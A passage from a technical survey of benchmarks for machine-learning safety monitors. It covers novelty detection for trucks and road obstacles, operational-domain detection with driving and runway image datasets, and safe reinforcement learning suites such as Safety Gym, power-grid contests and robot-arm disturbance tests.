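The nine detectors ranged from K-means, which here just measures the distance from the average normal segment, to neural networks. All nine had a fleet-average F1 of 0.64 or 0.65. Scores varied far more between trucks than between detectors. K-means scored 0.93 on one truck and 0.21 on another, and the other detectors mostly scored high and low on the same trucks.

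Hojjati and colleagues conclude that faults differ greatly between trucks and that some are very hard to tell from normal running. They may be right, but F1 also depends on how common faults are in the test. A detector that catches half the faulty segments and raises false alarms on 5 percent of normal ones has an F1 of 0.65 if half the test segments are faulty, and 0.41 if 5 percent are. Differences in how common faults are could therefore explain some of the spread between trucks. Nine very different methods score almost the same on each truck, so the data are more likely than the methods to explain the scores.

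To protect the company's secrets, the researchers used principal component analysis to replace the thirteen sensor readings with eight combinations that keep at least 95 percent of the variation across the fleet. This may also have hidden some faults, because no detector could find a fault that shows up mainly in the discarded variation. This is the same problem as with the overturned lorry, except that the dataset's makers removed the direction of variation before anyone trained a network. The combinations also make it impossible to tell which sensor set off an alarm.

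The paper describes the dataset as public, but access is on request. The technicians could label only the faults they recognised, so early faults that left no trace in the sensor data or maintenance reports probably count as normal. Still, the faults developed on their own in working vehicles, whereas somebody put the sleighs in SegmentMeIfYouCan on the road to photograph them.

### What a novelty benchmark should contain

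Benchmark makers can list the ways in which objects vary, even though they cannot list future novelties. The National Academies suggest "dimensions of variability" and give the height, width, colour and speed of other vehicles as examples. For road obstacles, one could add material, orientation, distance and whether the object moves. The makers would then collect or build objects that vary along each dimension and report the detector's results separately for each. Poor performance on overturned objects, for example, would then be visible rather than hidden in an average. Dimensions that nobody named would remain untested, but users could see which ones had been tested.

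Developers should never see the held-out kinds of object. Hiding only the labels, as SegmentMeIfYouCan does, is not enough when the pictures are public. The organisers could keep the pictures private too and run each team's program themselves. Some of the test objects should be specially made, because large models may have been trained on almost everything on the web. To support a claim that a detector misses fewer than 1 percent of kinds, the organisers would need about 300 kinds, roughly ten times as many as either track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has. They would also have to replace these kinds from time to time, since developers can learn from each published failure what to add to their training data.

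The test also needs harmless oddities as controls, such as a repainted lorry, a patch of new tarmac or an unusual shadow. Without them, a detector that flags anything unusual would score very well. SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track includes such controls to a modest extent by labelling odd-looking patches of road as drivable. Hours of ordinary driving are just as necessary for measuring false alarms. At ten images a second, a detector with one false alarm per 1,000 images would raise 36 an hour, and it would be dangerous for a car to brake that often for no reason.

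Finally, the score should depend on the errors of the component that the detector protects. Ferreira and colleagues already score their monitors in this way alongside the usual one, and the idea fits in a small table:

| | Component right | Component wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | needless interruption | error caught |
| No alarm | normal operation | silent error |

Silent errors are the dangerous ones. Suppose that a car meets 1,000 novel objects and its object detector handles 700 of them safely anyway, for example by treating a rickshaw as a car. One novelty detector flags 950 of the 1,000, but the 50 it misses are all among the 300 that the object detector gets wrong. Another flags only 800 but misses just 10 of those 300. The usual score prefers the first, with 95 percent detection against 80, although it leaves five times as many silent errors. (The numbers are invented.)

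Counting silent errors in each scenario and weighting them by severity would also give the failure rate used in the National Academies' risk formula. But the result would apply only to one component paired with one novelty detector, and would have to be measured again whenever either changed. A public benchmark could supply a few standard components for comparing novelty detectors on equal terms, and let manufacturers substitute their own components.

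## Driving images sorted by weather and light: towards a benchmark for operational-domain detection

Operational-domain detection is better defined than novelty detection because the designers have already written down the conditions in which the system may run. The National Academies consider operational-domain detectors easier to evaluate, but no public benchmark seems to exist for them. The closest substitutes are sets of driving images sorted by weather and light. One of these, ACDC, is close enough to show what a real benchmark would need.

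### Surrounding the domain with examples

A car restricted to motorways, daytime and good weather can leave its operational domain when night falls, when the weather turns bad or when it takes an exit ramp. The National Academies' method is to collect examples of every way of leaving, so that the examples "surround" the domain, and then train a classifier to tell conditions inside the domain from those outside it.

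The examples have to lie close to the boundary as well as all around it. Suppose the domain requires visibility of at least 300 metres, but the training images show either clear air or fog so thick that visibility is 50 metres. A classifier that sets its threshold at 100 metres separates these images perfectly. It will also let the car keep driving when visibility is 150 metres, and a test set of the same kind of images would not reveal the mistake.

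As with a novelty detector, engineers have to choose the threshold at which the classifier raises an alarm. The National Academies want a threshold that catches essentially all departures from the operational domain at an acceptable false-alarm rate, and they call choosing it a challenge.

### Why most alarms can be false

The difficulty is that departures are rare. Suppose that the car is outside its domain for 1 minute in 1,000, and that its detector catches 99 percent of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the others. In 100,000 minutes of driving, the results would be:

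| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Inside the domain | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The detector raises 1,098 alarms, and 999 of them, or 91 percent, are false. In general, if q is the share of time outside the domain, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are false = f(1 − q) / [f(1 − q) + dq].

To bring the share down to half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent.

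The 999 false alarms amount to one every 100 minutes. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how the car responds. If it asks the driver to take over, the false alarms are a nuisance, and drivers may learn to ignore the request, but if it stops on the hard shoulder, each one creates a hazard.

The same detector would look far better on a test set with equal numbers of images from inside and outside the operational domain, because only 1 percent of its alarms would be false. A benchmark should therefore report the false-alarm rate and the miss rate separately, and let users specify how often their system leaves the domain.

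A count of minutes also does not show how the errors are grouped. The 100 minutes outside the domain might be five foggy evenings of 20 minutes each. If the detector misses the first minute of an evening, it was slow, which matters a great deal in thick fog, whereas by the fifteenth minute the car should already have handed over control.

### ACDC: the same places in good and bad conditions

*ACDC* (2021) presents the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences from ETH Zurich. The researchers recorded street scenes in Switzerland in fog, rain, snow and darkness, with one intense adverse condition per recording. They used GPS positions to match each image with one of the same place in normal conditions.

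The dataset has 8,012 images. Half show one of four adverse conditions, with about 1,000 images of each, and the other half show matching views in normal conditions. All the adverse images and 1,503 of the normal ones have labels that assign a class to every pixel and separate individual objects such as cars. Each adverse image also has a mask marking regions where the content is uncertain, for example because fog hides it.

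ACDC is intended for segmentation and object detection. Its makers want to help develop cars that can drive in any conditions (level 5 automation). Hodge and colleagues point out that the operational domain of a level 5 system is the whole real world, so such a car could never leave it. ACDC's makers collected images of fog so that a car could learn to see through it, but a test of an operational-domain detector needs the same images to check that a car without this ability recognises when to stop driving itself.

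If all the foggy images in a dataset came from one valley, a classifier could score well by recognising the valley instead of the fog. ACDC's matched pairs prevent this by showing the same place in adverse and clear conditions. A benchmark could also score whole pairs, counting a detector as right only if it raises an alarm on the foggy image and none on the clear one. A detector that guessed would get a quarter of the pairs right. Other shortcuts remain. A snowy street and its clear partner were probably photographed in different seasons, so a detector could rely on bare trees instead of snow.

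### What ACDC lacks as a test

ACDC's labels do not refer to any particular car's domain. A clear daytime image of a town street is labelled normal in ACDC but lies outside the motorway car's domain. Someone would have to add the road type, which is possible wherever the GPS position is available. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) suggests filling such gaps with map data from OpenStreetMap and weather data from Open-Meteo. It also compares the domain that a dataset's makers defined with the conditions they recorded, and uses what is missing to decide what to record next. Weather services are a useful check because they do not depend on the camera, but they may miss a local patch of fog.

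The intensity of the conditions is a more serious problem. Intense fog or full darkness is easy to tell from a clear day, so a detector could score well and still miss drizzle, haze or dusk. The uncertainty masks could help a little, since the share of an image marked uncertain roughly indicates how much the conditions hide. However, a dark wood could produce a large uncertain area even in mild weather.

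Each ACDC recording has only one adverse condition, so the dataset cannot be used to test how a detector performs in rain at night. Its matched single images also cannot be used to measure how long a detector takes to react as conditions worsen.

*Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* gives some evidence that evaluating consecutive images together improves detection. In a test on Synthia, a set of computer-generated street scenes, the detector's scores for single images from inside and outside the domain overlapped. When the researchers evaluated 50 consecutive images together, covering about ten seconds, the two groups separated completely. The result is encouraging for slow changes such as nightfall. But a car at 120 kilometres an hour travels 333 metres in ten seconds, which is too far to drive into a fog bank before detecting it. Perfect separation is also likely to be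 easier on computer-generated scenes than on real roads.

BDD100K's labels suit the motorway example better than ACDC's. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses 10,000 BDD100K images labelled for weather, type of scene and time of day, so anyone can select those marked clear, highway and daytime. One of the paper's examples also shows the limits of domain detection. YOLOv5x6, a widely used object detector, fails on an image with exactly these three labels. An operational-domain detector should raise no alarm for this image, because the car is inside its domain, so another safeguard has to deal with the error.

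However, BDD100K lacks ACDC's matched views, and its labels are words instead of measurements. MUSES, a later dataset by Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, has 2,500 annotated images in varied weather, with synchronised recordings from sensors other than the camera. It would be suitable for testing detectors that combine several sensors.

### Describing the boundary in words and numbers

Labelling an image as inside or outside an operational domain requires a definition of that domain. Standards bodies have published taxonomies that list the properties a domain description should cover. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) cites three of them. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published its guide in April 2020, the British Standards Institution followed with PAS 1883 that August, and the international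 standard ISO 34503 appeared in August 2023. ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, has worked on OpenODD, a structured text format in which engineers can describe a domain so that software can read it. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* also argues for precise descriptions because users need to know a system's limits to avoid misusing it.

A taxonomy helps designers remember to mention the weather, but it does not settle where good weather ends. According to *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation*, existing definitions are often ambiguous, which makes it hard to check whether a dataset contains the conditions they name. "Daytime" might end at sunset or when the street lights come on. A definition that two people could apply in the same way might require the sun to be at least 6 degrees above the horizon, visibility of at least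 300 metres and less than half a millimetre of rain an hour. (These limits are invented.)

ISO 34503 also distinguishes the domain engineers design for from the target operational domain, meaning the real conditions the system may meet. Cappi and colleagues explain that nobody can fully specify the target domain, and that the designers are responsible for switching the system off outside the domain they chose. This limits the "surround" recipe, because the examples of departures have to come from the part of the real world that the designers left out, which they can't list in full.

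### Deriving the boundary from data

A list of ranges can also permit combinations it shouldn't. Suppose test drives covered speeds up to 130 km/h on dry roads and up to 60 km/h in heavy rain. A domain that allows speeds up to 130 km/h and rain up to heavy includes driving at 130 km/h in heavy rain, which nobody tested. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the ranges the taxonomy and the relations between them the ontology. They argue that experts can often state the ranges but find the relations almost impossible to write down in advance, especially when weather is involved.

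Their method works from recorded conditions instead. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measurements such as speed and rainfall, rescaled to comparable ranges. The method surrounds each recorded point with a smooth hill, which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For point i, with coordinates aᵢⱼ and widths wᵢⱼ, the height of the hill at a new condition x is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ × Σⱼ ((xⱼ − aᵢⱼ) / wᵢⱼ)²).

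The method sets the widths automatically from the distances between neighbouring points. It then combines all N hills into one score,

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

and treats x as inside the domain if α(x) is at least some threshold.

For example, if x lies one width from one recorded point and two widths from another, the two hills have heights of 0.61 and 0.14 at x, and the combined score is 0.66. With a threshold of 0.5, x is inside. A condition whose only nearby recorded point is three widths away scores 0.01 and is outside. Driving at 130 in heavy rain would probably fall outside too, because no recorded point is near it.

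If engineers also have records of conditions that are definitely outside, the method checks that each of these scores well below the threshold. If one scores too high, the method shrinks the hill that contributes most and checks again. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process ends and that, under their assumptions, the region converges in volume to the true one. The order of the records does not affect the result, which helps a certifier reproduce it.

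The threshold comes from inside records that the engineers hold back and from a limit on the share of inside conditions that the method may wrongly exclude. When a car uses the score as its detector, this limit is in effect the false-alarm rate. A seemingly strict limit of 1 percent would therefore lead to the 999 false alarms calculated above.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic benchmarks and one real aviation application. Synthetic benchmarks are a fair test of whether the method can recover a region that the researchers already know, but one application is weak evidence that it would work for something as varied as driving. Somebody must also decide which records count as inside the domain, and the method describes where a system has operated, which may differ from where it is safe. It also can't account for conditions that nobody measured. If the records include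 speed and rainfall but not road temperature, ice will have no effect on the boundary.

### Data inside, at the edge of and outside the domain

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues named this problem in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, presented at the SAFECOMP safety conference in 2023 and hosted by NASA. The paper's categories came from work on the aviation standard ED-324, but they apply to any domain defined by parameters with permitted ranges.

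The paper's example is a learned component for take-off. Its domain covers altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4. The engineers have too little data from airports below sea level, so the model inside the component covers only altitudes from 0 feet up.

| Category | Meaning | Example for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | in the interior of the domain | an ordinary take-off |
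| Edge case | one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Feasible corner case | several parameters at their limits, in a situation that can occur | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Infeasible corner case | several parameters at their limits, in a situation that cannot reasonably occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | inside only because of a data error | the same outlier, recorded as 2,000 feet |
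| Novelty | inside as written, but outside if the description were complete | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

The formal definition of a corner case requires "at least one" parameter to be at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case too. The paper's examples show that the intended minimum is two.

The categories depend on whether the domain is the model's or the component's. A take-off at −1,300 feet is outside the model's domain but inside the component's, so the component has to send it to another function. Outliers can also show that the domain is too small. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, and if the designers meant to include them, the written limit is wrong.

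"Novelty" here has a narrower meaning than an unfamiliar object. In the warm-air example, the domain description has only two parameters, altitude and speed, and temperature changes what the speed means. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may be unable to detect such cases, because if the designers had known which feature to monitor, they would have made it a parameter. For the motorway car, the equivalent is an icy bridge on a bright winter morning. The car is on a motorway, by day and in good weather, so a perfect operational-domain detector would raise no alarm.

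No benchmark for operational-domain detectors can measure this failure, because the labels come from the same incomplete description. The remedy is to look for component failures inside the domain and identify what they have in common. If many happen on cold mornings, temperature should become a parameter of the description.

### A domain check for runway images

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a simple operational-domain detector on the first version of LARD. It has no learned parts and rejects an image if any value of the aircraft's position or orientation is outside the permitted range for landing. The runway detector that it protects was trained only on images from inside those ranges.

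The runway detector made errors on 20.2 percent of 2,212 simulated test images. The domain check rejected 20.5 percent of all the images. Images with detector errors made up 4.6 percentage points of this, and images the detector had handled correctly made up the other 15.9. The detector was wrong on about 22 percent of the rejected images and 20 percent of the accepted ones, so rejecting a fifth of the images at random would have prevented almost as many errors.

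The check made no mistakes about position, because the simulator supplied exact values, so the result suggests that the runway detector works nearly as well just outside these limits as inside them. The boundary still matters, since the evidence for the system's safety covers only the inside. But a boundary in the wrong place reduces availability and adds little safety, and a benchmark that scores only agreement with the written boundary would not show this. The benchmark should also report how often the protected component fails on each side, as the better scores for novelty detection do.

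The rule-based check could not enforce the domain's limit to clear daylight because LARD does not record the weather. Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to the test images and tried a second monitor, which measures four properties of each image, including its brightness and the amount of visible edges, and rejects images with extreme values. They classify this monitor as a detector of distribution shift, but because fog is outside the written domain, their results are also a small test of operational-domain detection. The monitor rejected 40 percent of the images in light fog, 79 percent in medium fog and 95 percent in heavy fog.

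The monitor rejected 95 percent of the images with heavy fog, but it also rejected 19 percent of the original images without fog, which is far too many for a system in regular use. Its rejection rate fell to 40 percent as the fog got lighter, so a test with only intense weather, such as ACDC's, could greatly overstate a detector's performance.

### What an operational-domain benchmark should contain

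The benchmark's makers should first define the operational domain with numerical limits and publish the measurements behind each label, so that users with a different domain can relabel the same data using their own limits. Developers could then use the same recordings whether or not their car is allowed to drive in light rain.

The core of the benchmark should be continuous recordings in which a car gradually crosses the boundary of its operational domain, such as an hour of driving through sunset or a run into a fog bank. Instruments on the car would measure light, visibility and rainfall to determine when it crosses. The score would be the delay between the crossing and the alarm, at a stated number of false alarms per hour. Near the boundary, where the measurements are uncertain, a margin label like LARD's would avoid penalising either answer.

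A good detector can often warn the driver before the car leaves its operational domain, and drivers need some warning before taking over. For example, a car can calculate the time of sunset and find the next exit ramp on its map. The benchmark should give credit for early warning of such predictable departures, while fog and sudden rain will mostly test how quickly the detector reacts.

**Combinations of conditions.** A camera may work acceptably at dusk or in drizzle, but not in drizzle at dusk. Testing every combination is impractical, because ten parameters, each with a lower and an upper limit, give 1,024 combinations with all ten at a limit. There are only 180 ways to put two of them at a limit, and one recording can cover several, so testing pairs is feasible. It would miss a danger that needs three conditions at once, however. The makers should leave out combinations that can't occur,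 such as heavy snowfall at 30 degrees Celsius.

Camera images cannot reveal every departure from the operational domain. Kaakai and colleagues divide a domain's parameters into those describing the environment, the system's operation and the system's health. A camera mostly shows the environment, and only part of it. It may not show ice, and it cannot show that a radar has failed or that the brakes are worn. ACDC and BDD100K are collections of camera images, so a benchmark would have to add other data from the car, such as its position, outside temperature, wheel slip and fault reports.

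For each limit in the domain, the makers should also state which sensor could detect that the car has crossed it. If no sensor could, they have to change the limit. For example, the domain of a car that cannot detect ice could instead require an air temperature above 4 degrees. The car would then not drive on many cold but dry mornings, and the benchmark could measure how much driving time is lost.

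Like a novelty benchmark, an operational-domain benchmark needs long recordings of ordinary driving to measure false alarms. By the 3/n rule, showing that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm per 100 hours takes about 300 hours with no false alarms. The recordings should include low sun, tunnels and dirty windscreens, which could trigger an alarm while the car is still within its domain. Showing that the detector misses fewer than 1 percent of fog banks takes about 300 separate fog banks, with none missed.

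The National Academies want a separate test team for every learned component. Here, such a team makes it easier to collect test data for conditions outside the domain. It should work from the written domain without seeing the first team's list of departures from it. Both teams may still overlook the same departure, such as ice, so the makers should keep adding departures that cars encounter in service.

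## Safety Gym and its successors: benchmarks for reinforcement learning

Unlike the components described so far, such as the runway detector, a controller changes the situation it observes. In reinforcement learning, the controller practises over many attempts, called episodes, to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn a high total reward. A trajectory is the record of one episode's states, actions and rewards.

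Benchmarks for reinforcement learning are usually simulators, which can calculate the result of any action. A fixed set of recordings is a poor test of a policy because it doesn't show what would have happened if, for example, the controller had braked earlier. Recorded trajectories are more useful for training, especially when learning by trial and error would be dangerous.

### Reward and cost

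Designers used to discourage unsafe behaviour by subtracting a penalty from the reward. A delivery robot, for example, might earn one point per parcel and lose w points per collision. The robot learns that collisions are worth the time they save if w is too small, and may learn to stand still if w is too large. Nobody can calculate in advance which w would give, say, one collision per 1,000 parcels.

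Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed in 2019 that the field should keep the two quantities apart and solve a constrained problem:

maximise E[Σₜ rₜ] while keeping E[Σₜ cₜ] ≤ d.

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the cost, which counts unsafe events, and E is the average over many episodes. People choose the limit d, so they can specify an acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm find the right penalty.

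Critics object that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that it will assign no cost to a danger the writer forgets. Ray and colleagues reply that a program can learn costs from human judgments, just as it can learn rewards. They also expect costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. This is plausible, but they present it as a conjecture, and their benchmark doesn't test it because they wrote all the costs themselves.

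The constrained problem is close to the National Academies' risk formula. If the cost of each event reflected its severity, the average total cost would be the risk under one mix of scenarios, and the limit d would be the tolerance.

### Robots, tasks and hazards

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced a set of simulated environments for measuring progress on this problem. A controller drives one of three robots. Point slides around a flat surface, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of places. Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels of difficulty, making 27 environments. The nine easiest have no hazards and serve only to check that a method can learn the task.

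The other 18 environments contain a mix of circles on the ground that the robot must not enter, buttons it must not press, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator rearranges everything at the start of each episode, so a controller can't succeed by memorising a route. However, the same random generator produces the training and test layouts, so the standard test does not measure how a controller copes with distribution shift.

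The robot's simulated lidar has a separate channel for each kind of object, so the robot never mistakes a vase for a goal. This is sensible for comparing controllers, because perception errors don't affect the results. But a real car's controller has to act on the output of an object detector that sometimes misses objects.

The cost is 1 for every step in which the robot does anything unsafe and 0 for every other step. Touching a vase gives the same cost as hitting a gremlin, and doing both in the same step still gives a cost of 1.

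### The first results

Ray and colleagues tested five learning algorithms. Two of them, PPO and TRPO, try only to maximise reward and receive no information about costs. Two more are versions of these with an adjustable penalty. They seek a policy that maximises

total reward − λ × (total cost − d),

and they raise λ while the cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below. Mathematicians call λ a Lagrange multiplier. The fifth algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), calculates a new penalty from scratch at every update.

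Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was 25. The table shows averages over the 18 environments with hazards, scaled so that PPO's result is 1.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with adjustable penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with adjustable penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
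| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The two algorithms with adjustable penalties brought the cost close to the limit but lost at least two thirds of the reward. On Doggo, they earned 0 and 5 percent of PPO's reward, so they stayed safe mostly by failing to do the task. PPO could control Doggo well when it ignored the hazards. CPO broke the limit in nearly every environment, which contradicted the paper that introduced it. Achiam was an author of both papers, and the new one reports the contradiction plainly.

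The experiments used only three training runs per environment. Ray and colleagues warn that better tuning might improve any of the algorithms. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

The last column measures safety during training. Ray and colleagues included it because they expected robots to do more of their learning in the real world, and OpenAI gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. The algorithms were far from achieving this. Training Point or Car took 10 million steps, and a run that averaged exactly the limit would still include 250,000 unsafe steps. Algorithms of this type have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn from them. For a controller trained entirely in a simulator, though, crashes during training hurt nobody, so the relevant measure is the finished controller's cost.

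### What a limit of 25 permits

Safety Gym itself sets no limit on unsafe behavior. The limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 was a setting in the first experiments, and it is far too lenient for a safety-critical system. A car that behaved unsafely 2.5 percent of the time would do so for 90 seconds in every hour.

Step counts also don't measure how severe each event is. A fatal collision that lasts one step counts as 1, so a controller that caused one in every episode would stay well within the limit, while a controller that rested a wheel just inside a forbidden circle for 26 steps would exceed it.

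The average hides a further problem. Compare two controllers:

| | Unsafe steps per episode | Average | Average over the worst 5 percent of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | always 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Controller B | 0 in 39 episodes out of 40, and 1,000 in the other | 25 | 500 |

Both controllers meet the limit exactly, but B loses control completely in one episode out of 40. At ten steps a second, an episode lasts 100 seconds, so B would do this about once an hour.

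The last column shows the conditional value at risk, the average cost over a chosen percentage of all episodes, taken from the worst. Ray and colleagues mention it as another quantity that designers could limit. It separates the two controllers clearly, but it needs more data than an ordinary average because the worst 1 percent of 1,000 test episodes is only ten.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) criticises average cost for treating rare severe events like frequent mild ones. It proposes finding the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps in each episode and averaging those lengths across episodes. An episode with 25 separate one-step contacts with a vase would score 1, while an episode with a single contact lasting 25 steps would score 25. This is useful where harm grows with time, as when a car loses sight of a pedestrian for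 several frames in a row. The metric does not capture the severity of a crash that is over in one step. Because it is still an average, a controller with very long unsafe runs in a few episodes can also get the same score as one with a run of 25 unsafe steps in every episode.

*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of safety, taken from an earlier review. At the first, training encourages the controller to keep its average cost below a limit. At the second, the controller stays within the limit with a stated probability, and at the third it does so at every step. Most reinforcement learning aims for the first level. Methods from traditional control engineering can reach the other two, but only for fairly simple systems with a good mathematical model.

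A simulator makes it easy to look for rare failures. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 3,000 episodes without a disaster to show that fewer than one episode in 1,000 ends in one, and training the Point robot took the equivalent of 10,000 episodes. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take 300,000 times as many steps as that training run, and the result would apply only to the simulator.

### Newer suites and recorded trajectories

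*GUARD* (2023) extends Safety Gym with more algorithms, robots, tasks and ways of stating a constraint. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* introduces safe-control-gym, which also covers robustness and transfer to new conditions. It includes both traditional and learned control methods, so an engineer choosing a controller can judge whether learning is worth the extra effort.

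Safety-Gymnasium, which a group at Peking University released in 2023, is the most direct successor. It rebuilds Safety Gym on newer software and adds tasks with several robots and tasks in which the controller receives only camera images. The camera tasks reintroduce perception errors. Safety-Gymnasium keeps reward and cost separate, so the objections to average cost apply to it too.

DSRL, also from 2023, contains recorded trajectories for 38 tasks, some from Safety-Gymnasium and some from a driving simulator. Developers train a controller on the recordings, with no trial and error, then run it in the simulator to measure its reward and cost. This approach suits fields where exploration is unacceptable. But the recordings come from simulated robots and cars, so results on DSRL don't show whether the approach would work with the messier records of a real machine.

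### Keeping a power grid running

Safety Gym's vases and gremlins only loosely resemble real dangers. The Learning to Run a Power Network contests, organized by RTE, France's high-voltage grid operator, instead simulate the operation of a power grid, which is a real safety-critical system.

The controller acts every five minutes of simulated time. It can switch lines on and off, change how lines and power stations connect inside a substation, and adjust the output of some power stations. Each line has a safe current limit. If a line stays overloaded, the simulator disconnects it, and its current moves to other lines, which may then overload. The episode ends in failure when the grid can no longer supply its customers.

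One part of the 2020 contest included an opponent that disconnected power lines without warning, and the other varied the share of renewable power. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both. Its program used a learned policy to shortlist actions, then simulated them before choosing one. The organisers described one demonstration by the best program as superhuman. Yet the winning programs failed to prevent blackouts in some test scenarios, which no grid operator could accept.

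The contest defines failure much more clearly than Safety Gym does, because a blackout ends the episode and weighs heavily on the score. But the score is an average over scenarios, so a program can make up for a blackout in one by doing well in others. A safety benchmark should report the number of blackouts separately. The winner's method also uses the simulator both for training and for checking each action, so the check would miss any fault that the simulation left out.

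### Disturbances to a robot arm

A controller can also fail because its environment has changed since training. Novelty detection is harder to define for controllers than for images, because there are no object classes to hold out.

Haider and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The controller succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary episodes. They then changed the task in five ways, ran 100 episodes of each, and counted dangerous drops, meaning falls of more than 10 centimetres.

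The tests covered three novelty detectors. The first measures how far the current state is from the nearest state in the training data. The second predicts the next few states from the sequence so far, and the third, called PEDM, learns to predict how each action changes the state. The last two raise an alarm when their predictions are too far off.

The three detectors did about equally well on the usual measure, the area under the ROC curve, averaging 0.89 or 0.90. This area is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen disturbed step a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing scores 0.5.

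But an alarm is useful only if it comes early enough. To find the latest useful time for an alarm, Haider and colleagues replayed the episode for every dangerous drop, freezing the arm at earlier and earlier moments until the drop no longer happened. The average warning needed ranged from 10 to 20 steps, depending on the disturbance. The last column below converts their published rates into counts.

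| Change | Tasks completed | Dangerous drops | Preventable by freezing | Caught in time: nearest state / sequence / PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 14 | 52 | 51 | 43 / 49 / 51 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 | 3 / 4 / 13 |
| Ball instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 21 / 25 / 29 |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 11 / 8 / 9 |
| Box already moving | 44 | 68 | 27 | 12 / 22 / 20 |

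PEDM caught 122 of the 151 preventable drops and the nearest-state detector caught 90, although their usual scores were the same. The heavy box shows why, since it looks normal until the arm tries to lift it and so gives a detector that checks only single states almost no evidence of a problem. The simplest detector does best when the box starts in an unusual place.

Completing the task is also a poor sign of safety. With the heavy box, the arm completed the task in 82 episodes and dropped the box dangerously in 30, so at least 12 episodes were both successful and dangerous. A benchmark that reported only the success rate would hide these dangerous episodes.

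The published average detection rates, 52 to 65 percent, are lower than the counts in the table suggest, apparently because they include drops that no alarm could have prevented. For the moving box, freezing the arm helped in only 27 of 68 cases, so even a perfect detector would have scored 40 percent. This limit comes from the fallback, the action the system takes after an alarm, and a better fallback might have prevented more drops. Freezing is reasonable for a robot arm but would be unsafe for an aircraft.

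The detectors also raised alarms in more than 80 percent of the disturbed episodes that had no dangerous drop. They had correctly detected a change, but it was not dangerous. False alarms could also be a problem in ordinary operation. The threshold was set to flag 1 percent of normal steps, and an episode lasts about 50 steps, so about 39 percent of ordinary episodes would contain a false alarm if the errors were independent. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster.

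### OOD-RL-Bench

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) offers a common framework for such tests. Users can add their own detectors, disturbances and simulators. The published results come from one simulator, LunarLander, in which a controller lands a small spacecraft using three engines.

Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested them on 20 flights for each of nine disturbances. Every disturbance began a third of the way through the flight. They added five of the disturbances to the recordings afterwards and applied the other four during the flight. The scores are again areas under the ROC curve. The delay is the average number of steps from the start of the disturbance to the best-scoring detector's alarm, and a delay of 334 means the detector never raised an alarm.

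| Disturbance | When added | Best score | Delay of that detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | afterwards | 0.999 | 0 |
| Readings that drop to zero | afterwards | 0.998 | 1 |
| Readings shuffled in time | afterwards | 0.999 | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | afterwards | 0.997 | 0 |
| Late readings | afterwards | 0.697 | 323 |
| Stuck engine command | in flight | 0.919 | 45 |
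| Every movement enlarged | in flight | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movement enlarged only when the main engine fires | in flight | 0.636 | 334 |
| Movement enlarged gradually | in flight | 0.869 | 326 |

Corrupted readings were mostly easy to detect, but changes in the physics were hard to detect. PEDM had the best average score, 0.874, and came first on all three kinds of enlarged movement. This result agrees with the robot-arm study. The agreement is reassuring because Haider had helped to develop PEDM, whereas Mittag and colleagues work elsewhere.

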